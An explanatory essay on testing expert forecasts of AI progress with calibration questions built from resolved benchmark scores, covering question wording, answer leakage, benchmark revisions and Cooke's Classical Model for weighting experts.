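# Using resolved benchmark results to test expert forecasts of AI performance

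## What a calibration question is and what it is meant to show

The organiser of a forecasting exercise asks calibration questions to test the forecaster, who doesn't know the answers. The organiser already knows them, or will know them before anyone uses the forecasts. The exercise is meant to answer a target question about the future, such as how well AI systems will do on some test in five years. Calibration questions are useful if an expert's answers to them show how far to trust her answer to the target question. Whether they do so for forecasts of AI performance depends on what the questions ask and on how AI progresses between the known answers and the target date.

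### Benchmarks, frontier scores and resolution

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. A system's score is the percentage of problems it solves. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compares the problems to ones that a doctoral student in mathematics might spend several days solving. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-back set of 50.

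The frontier score is the best score that any AI system has reached on a benchmark by a given date, so it cannot fall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which reviews a survey by the website AI Digest, gives a frontier score of 2.0% on FrontierMath in late 2024. OpenAI's model o3 raised it to 24% before the end of that year, and it had reached 40.7% by the end of 2025.

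A forecasting question asks for such a number before it exists, for example the frontier score on FrontierMath on 31 December 2025. Resolution means settling the answer by a rule and a source that the organiser fixed in advance. A prediction market on this question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, named AI Digest as its source and offered traders score ranges. A reported score exactly on the boundary between two ranges would count towards the higher one.

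Rules like these matter because organisers can record different scores for the same benchmark. Murphy and colleagues give 19% as the baseline at the time of their survey, which began in June 2025, but the AI Digest survey had already recorded 24% for o3 in December 2024. The best score to date cannot fall, so the two organisers must have counted different results. A forecaster who predicted the year's progress perfectly could still have missed by several points because she had the wrong set of results in mind.

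### How experts state a forecast, and how organisers score it

A single number doesn't show how sure the expert is, so organisers often ask for quantiles. The expert gives the outcome a 5% chance of falling below her 5% quantile, a 50% chance of falling below her median (the 50% quantile), and a 95% chance of falling below her 95% quantile. For example, an expert might have given 25%, 40% and 65% as her quantiles for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. These divide the scale into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The actual score, 40.7%, fell in the third range, just above her median. It would also have fallen between the outer quantiles of a colleague who answered 3%, 40% and 95%, but a range that wide would have given the organiser very little information.

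In *Expert Elicitation*, Colson and Cooke (2018) describe a tradition in which experts typically state the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Murphy and colleagues usually ask for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. Half of all outcomes should fall outside the range from the 25% to the 75% quantile, and that range shows little about how large a surprise the expert allows for. The analyst has to assume a shape for the tails to draw a full distribution from those answers.

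Other questions have a yes-or-no answer and call for a single probability. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. The usual score for such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. For two imaginary forecasters on this question it comes out as follows:

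- A forecaster who said 10% scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01.
- A forecaster who said 60% scores (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36.

Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecast and 1 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets 0.25. The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the first forecaster believes the chance is 10%, she expects a score of 0.09 when she says so and 0.10 when she rounds down to zero, so overstating her confidence makes her score slightly worse on average.

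However, one question is very weak evidence of who forecasts better. If a system had passed 85% in time, the first forecaster would have scored 0.81 and the second 0.16. Organisers therefore average each forecaster's scores over many questions.

### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Calibration is primarily a property of stated probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. For quantile forecasts, about one outcome in ten should fall outside the range between her 5% and 95% quantiles.

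A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be of little help. If three in ten questions of some type resolve Yes and she answers 30% to every one, her probabilities match the observed frequency exactly, but they don't show which events are more likely to happen. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), which tests language models as forecasters, splits the Brier score for this reason. One part, calibration, measures how far the probabilities differ from the observed frequencies, and the other, refinement, measures how well the forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't.

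An organiser calibrates an expert by testing her and perhaps giving her answers more or less weight as a result. *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) calibrates its security experts by asking, among other things, how many new types of ransomware appeared over the last year, and turns the answers into weights that sum to one. This leaves the experts' own forecasts unchanged. Colson and Cooke warn that the word "calibrate" can suggest that analysts correct an expert the way a technician corrects an instrument that reads two degrees too high. When calibration means a property of the expert's probabilities, they prefer to call it "statistical accuracy". A calibration question takes its name from the testing, and statistical accuracy is one of the things it tests.

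### Why the organiser needs a test at all

The target question resolves too late to help people decide which forecasters to believe. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked a panel of AI experts to forecast the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030. The median forecast was 75%. A quarter of the panel expected 60% or less, while 23% expected at least 90%, which the researchers treat as saturation. Anyone planning around one of these forecasts in 2025 had to choose between them five years before the end date. A question about a highest score can resolve early if scores rise fast enough, but by then the people who needed the forecast have already had to act.

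Forecasters may have no track record on broader targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive only once, so nobody can have a record of predicting it correctly. The review also cites an analysis by Armstrong and Sotala of 95 older predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past failed predictions.

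Evidence collected by Colson and Cooke suggests that reputation is a poor substitute for calibration questions. They report a review by Burgman and colleagues of six expert panels whose members rated one another. The ratings tracked years of experience and publication records, but not how well the experts answered questions with known answers.

Testing experts on known quantities comes from structured expert judgment, a set of methods for collecting and combining experts' probabilities under fixed procedures. The field developed around nuclear safety. Colson and Cooke recount that in 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented how it had gathered expert opinions and opened the process to scientific review, which exposed large disagreements and no agreed way to judge between them. In 1988, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs proposed scoring experts against data, and Cooke's Classical Model,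 the best-known method of this kind, followed. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) describes how the European Commission and the US regulator used structured expert judgment during the 1990s in a joint study of uncertainty in computer models of nuclear accidents. The approach has since spread to volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and the melting of ice sheets, which *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) lists among its typical uses. The field's usual term for the quantity behind a calibration question is "seed variable".

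In a study of the North American Great Lakes, which Colson and Cooke describe at length, the calibration questions were closely related to the target questions. Rothlisberger and colleagues wanted to know what invasive species arriving by ship had cost the region. They asked nine experts 13 calibration questions about quantities such as the commercial fish catch and the days anglers spent fishing in 2006. Nobody had the figures at the time, but US government agencies later published them in annual reports. The 41 target questions were about the same quantities in 2025, and about what they would have been if the species had never arrived. No future report will show what would have happened without the species, so the experts could only be tested on related questions.

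AI forecasters have also tried calibration questions, but these can be scored only once they resolve. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 and included four calibration questions about milestones that might plausibly occur within three years. Two concerned self-driving cars, with deadlines at the end of 2019 and of 2021. Some of the questions were still open when the researchers wrote up their results, so they could not score the experts as planned. Instead, they used a cruder test, separating out the 41 of 157 experts who had given a probability of exactly 0% or 100% to any calibration question, because they reasoned that nobody without inside information should be certain about the future. They described the results as inconclusive. A large part of the appeal of using benchmark results that have already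 resolved is that researchers can score the answers immediately.

### The three premises

An organiser who trusts a forecaster on the target because she did well on the calibration questions relies on three premises. Any one of them can be false even if the other two are true.

The first premise is that the questions measure forecasting ability and not something easier. An expert who remembers a published score will appear to have foreseen it. One who simply extends the trend in last year's results may do just as well as one who understands why the scores are rising. The date on which people answer can also matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, Epoch AI found that some of the more cautious forecasters had reasoned from a record of 55%, probably because the survey page still showed that number after o3 had reached about 71%. The median forecast was 88% and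 the outcome was 80.9%. Because the median forecast was too high, starting from an outdated figure could have brought a forecaster closer to the right answer and made her look skilled.

The organiser's second premise is that the ability carries over to the target question. Colson and Cooke rule out general-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, because success on them does not predict how well experts assess quantities in their own field. Using questions from within the field removes that mismatch but leaves others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* contrasts a short, well-specified question, whether an AI system will pass 90% on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU by 2025, with the question of when systems will reach human-level general intelligence. Good calibration on one does not guarantee good calibration on the other. A target question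 about a benchmark score five years out falls somewhere between the two, and it takes evidence to establish how close it is to the easier one.

The third premise is that the process that produced the known answers will still operate when the target resolves. If the known answers all followed one steady trend, a good score on them may show only that the expert expected that trend to continue. In FrontierMath, o3 raised the record from 2.0% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that, by the end of 2024, this one result had already passed the median pre-o3 forecast for the end of 2025. Whether it was a single jump or the start of a trend break (a lasting change in the rate or form of progress), the scores from before o3 were a poor guide to the year that followed.

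An organiser can partly address the first premise by choosing questions whose answers the experts are unlikely to remember and by comparing their forecasts with a mechanical extension of the trend. Resolved short-range and long-range forecasts give some evidence on the second. The third is harder to test because it concerns the years between the last known answer and the target date, which no calibration question with a known answer can cover.

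## Building a question set from past benchmark results

An organiser can turn a past benchmark score into a calibration question by asking the expert to forecast it as if from an earlier date (a retrodiction). The difficulty is recreating the expert's position on that date, before anyone knew the score.

### Choosing benchmarks and an as-of date

The organiser needs benchmarks with dated results and a scoring rule that stayed the same throughout. Few qualify. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a collection of forecasting questions based on 4,760 scientific events from January 2024 to March 2026. Nearly all the events are findings from published papers, and only 59 come from benchmark leaderboards.

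Many of the usable scores also come from the same few sources. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record used to forecast AI progress. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his sample. He calculates that the sample is only as varied as one drawn equally from 1.85 sources. Costa selected the sample himself, so these proportions don't describe all AI evaluations. Still, if METR's method overstates progress, it will bias the answers to all questions based on METR's results in the same direction, and an expert who makes the same error will look accurate on all of them.

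The organiser then fixes an as-of date, the day from which the expert is to forecast. An expert who answers in October 2026 with an as-of date of 30 April 2026 should use only what was public by then. If the date is recent, someone who follows the field closely may remember the score. An older date makes this less likely, but the expert will know more about the period as a whole. For example, an expert asked to forecast FrontierMath scores as of November 2024 may have forgotten every number but still know that OpenAI was about to announce o3.

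The organiser also has to decide which date to use for a result, since researchers may post a paper online months before a journal publishes it. Wu and colleagues search several publication databases and take the earliest date they find. Similarly, a developer may announce a benchmark score when it releases a model, and an independent tester may confirm the score later. If the organiser uses the later date, the "future" score may already have been public on the as-of date.

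Finally, the expert needs the data a well-informed person would have had on the as-of date, including at least the frontier score and earlier scores with their dates. Without these, the organiser is partly testing who knows the latest figure. The SWE-bench Verified forecasters, for example, seem to have started from an outdated 55%. The data should come from a copy of the leaderboard saved at the time, because the current page may include late additions and corrections. Supplying past scores makes it easier for experts to extend the trend, but they could have looked those scores up at the time.

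### One question in three forms

OSWorld-Verified is a benchmark that tests how well AI systems operate a computer. Wu and colleagues give its frontier score in April 2026 as 79.60%. An organiser could put the following text in front of the expert, whichever form the question takes:

> Answer as if today were 30 April 2026. The highest published score on OSWorld-Verified is 79.60%. A score counts if the system's developer or the benchmark's maintainers published it on or before the deadline. We will settle the answer using copies of the leaderboard and developers' announcements saved the day after the deadline, and will ignore later corrections.

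The question itself could then be any of these:

- Score by a date: What will the highest score be on 31 May 2026? Give your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.
- Date of a threshold: In which month will a system first score at least 83%? Give your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, using "after April 2027" for any that fall later than that.
- Yes or no: Will any system score at least 83% by 31 May 2026? Give a probability.

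Wu and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May 2026. The threshold question therefore resolves to May 2026 and the yes-or-no question to Yes. The answer to the score question is 83.4%, unless another system did better before the end of the month. Before anyone knew the answer to the threshold question, Wu and colleagues asked six language models a version of it, and all six gave a later date.

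Questions that ask for a score keep the most information, because the organiser can see how far off each expert was and in which direction. They work badly once scores approach 100%, because all sensible forecasts are then nearly the same.

Asking for a date reveals part of the answer if the expert knows that every question has already resolved, because she can infer that some system reached the threshold between the as-of date and today. CUSP shows how much knowing the rough timing can raise a score. Wu and colleagues score a date forecast as exp(−0.1d), where d is the number of months by which it misses, so an exact answer scores 1 and an answer six months out scores 0.55. On events after its training data ended, OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.178. Giving the average date of those events every time would have scored 0.578. The organiser can reduce this advantage by including some thresholds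 that no system has reached yet and telling the experts that it has done so.

A yes-or-no question is easy to answer and score, but it ignores the margin. A score of 82.9% in May would have changed the answer to the OSWorld question to No, although it would have indicated almost the same ability. Thresholds taken from past results have all been passed, so the organiser also has to create questions that resolve No. Wu and colleagues do this by raising the threshold. One CUSP question is whether a system would score 90% on the programming benchmark Aider Polyglot by June 2025, when the best scores were about 85%. For claims taken from papers, they count the answer as No if the paper doesn't support the higher threshold. This is risky because another research group may have met it. For a benchmark, the organiser can check every published score.

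Small details in a question's wording can also hint at the answer or make it ambiguous. Another CUSP question asks when an AI system will reach 21.60% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects. An expert could guess from the decimals that this is a system's actual score, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached in June 2025. A round threshold would have avoided this hint. The same question specifies that the system may not use tools such as web search. By April 2026, the frontier score was 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, so omitting this condition would have left the relevant score uncertain by about eight points.

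### Checking the questions before use

Draft questions need a lot of checking. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* describes a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch in which AI agents draft questions and add precise resolution rules. Other agents then check each question separately for ambiguity, for whether research and good judgment would improve the answer, and for whether someone will be able to resolve it. Of 14,073 drafts, 1,499 remained after these checks and the removal of duplicates.

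An expert forecaster then resolved 100 of the surviving questions by hand and had to annul three. One relied on a source that had stopped collecting data during a US government shutdown, and the other two on sources that didn't publish the required figure. FutureSearch estimates that about 4% of its questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus.

Past results avoid much of this problem because the organiser can confirm that the source exists before asking anyone, but the organiser can still record the wrong answer. FutureSearch's automated resolver got 4 of the 100 questions wrong, including two that it should have annulled. In a short question set, one error can matter a lot. An expert who gave 90% to something that happened should get a Brier score of 0.01, but gets 0.81 if the organiser recorded the answer as No.

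### Keeping the answer from the expert

#### Retrodiction, with recognised items skipped

The easiest method is to use published results and ask experts to skip any they recognise. In a study of 100 AI-related events, Wu and colleagues recruited people after many of the events had happened and told them to skip a question if they thought they recognised the paper, benchmark result or event behind it. The participants and GPT-4o worked from the same packets of evidence, which the researchers had collected through date-restricted web searches.

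| Type of question | Human participants | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, correct answers | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Choice of four technical approaches, correct answers | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| Date, average score (1 is exact) | 0.65 | 0.54 |

With 100 events, a 20-point gap on the yes-or-no questions is unlikely to be luck. But because of the design, I don't think it measures foresight alone.

The participants and GPT-4o had identical packets but different background knowledge, although Wu and colleagues describe the information conditions as identical. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, whereas the participants had lived through the period they were forecasting. Someone who has never heard of a particular paper from 2025 still knows roughly what AI systems could do by the end of that year. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't completely rule out familiarity with published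 work. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how people compare with newer models.

Letting experts skip questions whose results they recognise causes its own problems if the scores will decide how much weight each expert gets. An expert who recognises a result gains by answering anyway, and the organiser can't easily tell. An honest, well-read expert skips more questions than her colleagues, so her score comes from a more obscure and possibly harder set. The organiser could compare experts using only the questions they all answered, but there may be very few of these.

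Even experts who follow the instructions are exposed to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known. Suppose an organiser asks experts to forecast the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2024 as if it were early December that year, when the record was 2.0%. An expert may have forgotten o3's score but vaguely remember that something surprising happened that winter, so she sets her 95% quantile at 30% instead of the 8% she would have chosen at the time. Without cheating or recognising the answer, she appears to have allowed for a large surprise. The bias therefore helps experts most on questions about sudden jumps, where the organiser most wants to know who would have anticipated the result.

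Researchers can partly check for hindsight by comparing the retrodictions with forecasts that people recorded at the time. If today's experts do about as well as those forecasters on ordinary questions but much better on questions with surprising results, hindsight is a likely explanation.

#### Results that exist but are unpublished

Questions about unpublished results prevent experts from answering from memory. The Great Lakes study used fishing statistics that government agencies had yet to release. More recently, Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether access to language models improves people's laboratory skills when it contacted the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, in August 2025. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters predicted the outcome before learning the results.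 Superforecasters, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments, were more accurate than the experts in biosecurity or virology.

Few such results exist, and the organiser depends on someone else to share them and keep them secret. Insiders are a particular problem for AI benchmarks, because staff at AI companies may know the scores of unreleased models and are often the people whose forecasts an organiser wants. The organiser would have to ask each of them which scores they have seen and exclude those questions.

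An organiser can also use an unpublished or very recent result without meaning to. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models gained several hypothetical capabilities. One of these was matching a top-performing team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the experts also estimated when models would do this. Models had already reached that level or reached it soon afterwards.

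If a model could already match the team of virologists when the experts answered, the experts misjudged the present, and closer attention to existing systems might have corrected them. If it reached that level later, they misjudged the speed of progress. A model's release date alone doesn't settle which mistake they made, because a comparison also requires such a team to take the test. To use this kind of threshold as a calibration question, the organiser would need to record when each expert answered, when the model became available, when someone ran the comparison and when the result became public. Only the first and last of these dates show whether an expert could have looked up the answer.

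#### New questions that resolve in time

The safest method is to ask about results that nobody has yet and wait for them. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) test forecasters only on questions with no known answer when the forecasts are due. They release a new set every two weeks and prepare the questions ten days before the deadline, which leaves time to survey people. Questions drawn from regularly updated datasets resolve between seven days and ten years later. An organiser who needs weights within three months could use the resolution dates at 7, 30 and 90 days.

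This prevents experts from relying on memory or hindsight, but it means asking about very short periods. A frontier score often stays the same for a week or a month, so an expert who always predicts no change may do very well. Longer periods give a better test but may outlast the project, as happened to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who still had some open questions when they wrote up their study.

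Until a question from a prediction market or forecasting platform resolves, Karger and colleagues score each forecast against the previous day's crowd forecast. This would be a poor way to weight experts, since in the meantime it penalises anyone who correctly disagrees with the crowd.

### Leakage when the forecaster is a language model

An organiser may put the same questions to a language model, either to compare it with the experts or to include it among them. If the model's training data extend beyond the as-of date, they may include the answers, and the model can't reliably skip questions it recognises. Karger and colleagues point out that a fixed set of resolved questions therefore becomes obsolete as newer models appear. A model's knowledge cutoff is also usually an estimate, and later stages of training may add more recent information.

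Searching the web can also reveal later information, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains why restricting a search engine to earlier dates doesn't prevent this. Website owners update pages without changing the publication date, comments and sidebars contain current material, and the search engine may have no record of when a page first appeared. It also ranks old pages with a current algorithm, which may favour those that later events made important.

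*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) measures the damage on several hundred resolved forecasting questions:

- With Google's date filter, at least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions, and a page directly revealed the answer for 41%.
- With DuckDuckGo's filter, the corresponding figures were 81% and 55%.

In a forecasting experiment with the Google results, the Brier score was 0.24 with documents free of leaks and 0.10 with documents that stated or strongly hinted at the answer. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so nearly all of the apparent skill came from the leaks.

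CUSP makes a similar comparison for dates. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.31 on events after its training data ended when search was restricted to earlier information, and 0.75 when search was unrestricted. Wu and colleagues try to limit leakage by removing names and acronyms that a paper introduced, because these would identify the result. For free-text answers, they also use a second model to check for names of systems or datasets that didn't exist yet.

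Human experts with a web browser face the same leaks, so telling them to use a date filter isn't enough. It is safer to give both people and models a fixed set of pages saved on or before the as-of date.

### When the known answer changes

A past result often depends on the version of the benchmark and on how someone ran it, so it may not have one correct value. AI Digest, for instance, revised its resolution of an OSWorld question in its 2025 survey. Saving a copy of the source on a fixed day settles which number to use, but that number may not measure what the expert was trying to forecast.

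Costa examines what happens when a benchmark's maintainers replace it, using METR's revision of its time horizon measure from version 1.0 to 1.1. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take humans. Costa fits a straight line to the logarithms of the scores of the seven systems with results on both versions. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor, so growth would look the same on both. He finds a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a doubling on the old version becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and a trend that doubled every seven months appears to double in less than six.

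An expert could therefore predict growth correctly on version 1.0, using the data available at the time, and still lose points because the organiser took the answer from version 1.1. Seven systems are too few to establish the exact size of the effect. The interval for the slope only just excludes 1, although the slope stays between 1.126 and 1.275 whichever system Costa leaves out.

His second comparison is between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. Only six systems in his sample have scores on both, and the conclusion depends on the scale. In percentage points the slope is 1.312, which suggests that the new benchmark spreads systems further apart. On the logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the slope is 0.976, close to the 1 that would mean no change in spread. The interval on that scale runs from 0.793 to 1.159, which is too wide to conclude that the two benchmarks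 are interchangeable. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 would take about 23 systems for this pair and 31 for METR's, if the scores were as noisy and as spread out as in his samples. Until comparisons that large exist, an organiser should keep each question within one version of a benchmark.

A benchmark can also have faulty items while its name and version stay the same. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. The frontier score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 problems unsolved, so faulty tests could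 account for most of the remaining gap. The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which would raise scores. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was above the published score, but it is hard to tell how much of that error came from misjudging AI progress and how much from problems with the tests.

The result also depends on the test harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and passes its actions back. Costa points out that changing the harness may change the score even if the model stays the same. For example, a model might score 60% with a standard harness that the testers use for every company's models, and 95% with one that adds the developer's own features for handling long tasks.

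Both numbers would be valid, so a question that asks for the best score without naming the harness would have two answers 35 points apart. An expert who predicted a range of 45% to 85% would be right under one answer and wrong under the other. If the original wording doesn't settle which answer applies, and the choice changes which experts look accurate, the organiser should drop the question.

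## Scoring experts and turning scores into weights

Once the calibration questions have resolved, the organiser knows where each outcome fell in every expert's stated ranges and can decide how much each expert should count towards the forecast of the target. Cooke's Classical Model does this by a fixed procedure. It scores every expert for statistical accuracy and informativeness, multiplies the two scores, and uses the products as weights in an average of the experts' forecasts. The model's name comes from an analogy with classical hypothesis testing, which supplies the accuracy score (Cooke and Goossens, 2008, *TU Delft expert judgment data base*).

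### The accuracy score

An expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles divide the possible results into four bins, with stated probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The accuracy score measures how surprising the actual counts in the bins would be if those probabilities were right.

Let N be the number of questions, pₖ the stated probability of bin k, and sₖ the share of outcomes that fell in it. The organiser calculates

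T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero when the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and grows as they move apart. If the probabilities are right and the questions are independent, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (the four shares add up to one, so only three can vary freely). The accuracy score is the p-value, the probability that such a variable would be at least as large as the T the organiser observed.

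Suppose two experts answer ten questions about past benchmark scores. Five of the scores were above Expert A's medians and five were below. Expert B expected slower progress, and five of the scores were above her 95% quantiles.

| Where the outcome fell | Stated probability | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 5% quantile | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 0.45 | 5 | 2 |
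| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 0.45 | 5 | 3 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.05 | 0 | 5 |
| T | | 2.11 | 17.35 |
| Accuracy score | | 0.55 | 0.0006 |

For A, T = 20 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)] = 2.11. For B, the top bin contributes 20 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) = 23.03 and the two middle bins subtract 5.68, so T = 17.35. A calibrated expert would do at least as badly as B about six times in ten thousand.

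A's score is well below 1 because one outcome in ten should have fallen outside her outer quantiles and none did. The highest possible score on ten questions is 0.83, when the numbers of outcomes in the four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. Scores as low as B's are common among real experts. Calleo recalculated the scores of 453 experts in 45 published studies and found that 75.1% were below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Cooke and Goossens don't reject experts on this basis, and use the p-value only to measure how well the data support an expert's probabilities.

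The score depends only on which bin each outcome falls in. B would get 0.0006 whether the five high results exceeded her 95% quantiles by one point or by forty. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of Dutch office rents in which averaging the five experts equally gave medians slightly closer to the actual rents than the performance-weighted forecast did. The equal average still scored only 0.06 for accuracy, against 0.33 for the performance-weighted forecast, because only 4 of the 16 rents were above its medians.

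### The information score

An expert could do well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For one question, the information score is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the share of the whole scale that bin k takes up. The organiser averages this over all the questions. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over the scale scores zero.

In the earlier imaginary FrontierMath example, with a scale from 0% to 100%, the expert who answered 25%, 40% and 65% gets an information score of 0.58, while her colleague who answered 3%, 40% and 95% gets 0.02. If the first expert moved her outer values halfway to her median, giving 32.5%, 40% and 52.5%, her score would roughly double to 1.18. The calculation doesn't use the outcome, so an expert can always raise her information score by narrowing her ranges, but her accuracy score will suffer if the outcomes then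 fall outside them.

Information scores depend on the range of values used to calculate them. This range usually runs from the lowest to the highest value among the experts' answers and the actual outcome, extended by 10% at each end. One expert's extreme answers can therefore change everyone's information score, and scores from different studies aren't comparable. This is not a problem for most benchmarks, because benchmark scores have natural limits.

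### From scores to a pooled forecast

An expert's weight before scaling is her accuracy score times her information score, or zero if her accuracy score is below a cut-off. The organiser then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to one.

Accuracy affects the product much more than informativeness does. If A and B are equally informative, A gets about 919 times B's weight, which leaves B with 0.1% of the total. If B's forecasts were twice as informative as A's, B would still get 0.2%. Informativeness matters mainly between experts with similar accuracy scores.

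To set the cut-off, the organiser tries different values and excludes the experts who fall below each one. The remaining experts' weighted average also gives a distribution for every calibration question, so the organiser can score it like another expert. The organiser then keeps the cut-off that gives this average the highest product of accuracy and information. Often, very few experts remain. In 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight.

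Now suppose the organiser asks A and B for the best score on some benchmark at the end of 2030. A's quantiles are 60%, 80% and 95%, and B's are 40%, 55% and 70%. With probability spread evenly within each bin, A gives a 72.5% chance of a score above 70%, and B gives 5%. The pooled forecast is the weighted average of these probabilities:

- With equal weights, the chance is 39% and the pooled median is about 66%.
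- With performance weights, the chance is 72% and the pooled median is 80%.

The second forecast is almost identical to A's. A reader who sees only the pooled result wouldn't know that half the panel had thought a score above 70% very unlikely, so the organiser should publish the individual forecasts and weights beside it.

This way of averaging probabilities is called linear pooling. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) weighted eight experts' judgments about the US steel industry. They contrast linear pooling with logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the experts' distributions together. The logarithmic pool gives a value zero probability if any one expert does, whereas linear pooling keeps every value that any expert with positive weight considers possible.

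Averaging the experts' quantiles is simpler but tends to produce overconfident forecasts. For A and B it would give 50%, 67.5% and 82.5%. This range is much narrower than the equal-weighted linear pool's 41% to 94%, even though the two experts disagree strongly. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports a test of this method by Bamber and colleagues, in which the averaged quantiles had an accuracy score below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies.

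### Testing the weights on the questions that set them

Performance weights are not mathematically guaranteed to beat equal weights, as Cooke and Goossens acknowledge, so the case for them is empirical. Their 45 studies included 521 experts on subjects from nuclear safety to banking. In 27 studies, the performance-weighted forecast had a higher product of accuracy and information than both the equal-weighted forecast and the best single expert. In the 15 studies where one expert received all the weight, the performance-weighted forecast was identical to the best expert's. Equal weights scored highest in one study, and the best expert did in two.

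However, the weights had been set using the same questions. This in-sample comparison favours the method with more freedom to fit the data. The organiser chooses the cut-off that maximises the score of the performance-weighted forecast, whereas equal weights have nothing to adjust. An out-of-sample test sets the weights on some questions and scores the forecasts on others.

Ideally those other questions would be the targets, but in most studies nobody ever observes them. Researchers instead divide the calibration questions into a training set, which determines the weights, and a test set. Colson and Cooke recount several attempts with conflicting results:

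- Clemen (2008) left out one question at a time. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.
- Lin and Cheng used the same method on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, then found no significant difference when they expanded the sample to 40.
- Cooke took the 13 panels with at least 16 questions and split each set in half, using each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons.

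Colson and Cooke argue that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, one expert always gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and the other always gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the experts deserve equal weights, and their pooled forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, so the pool gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head reverses the weights, so the pool gives the omitted head only a 32% chance too.

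The bias is real, but the example makes it look as large as possible because the two experts are equally good, so weighting them by past results can only add noise. The example doesn't show how much of the difference between Clemen's results and Cooke's comes from the bias.

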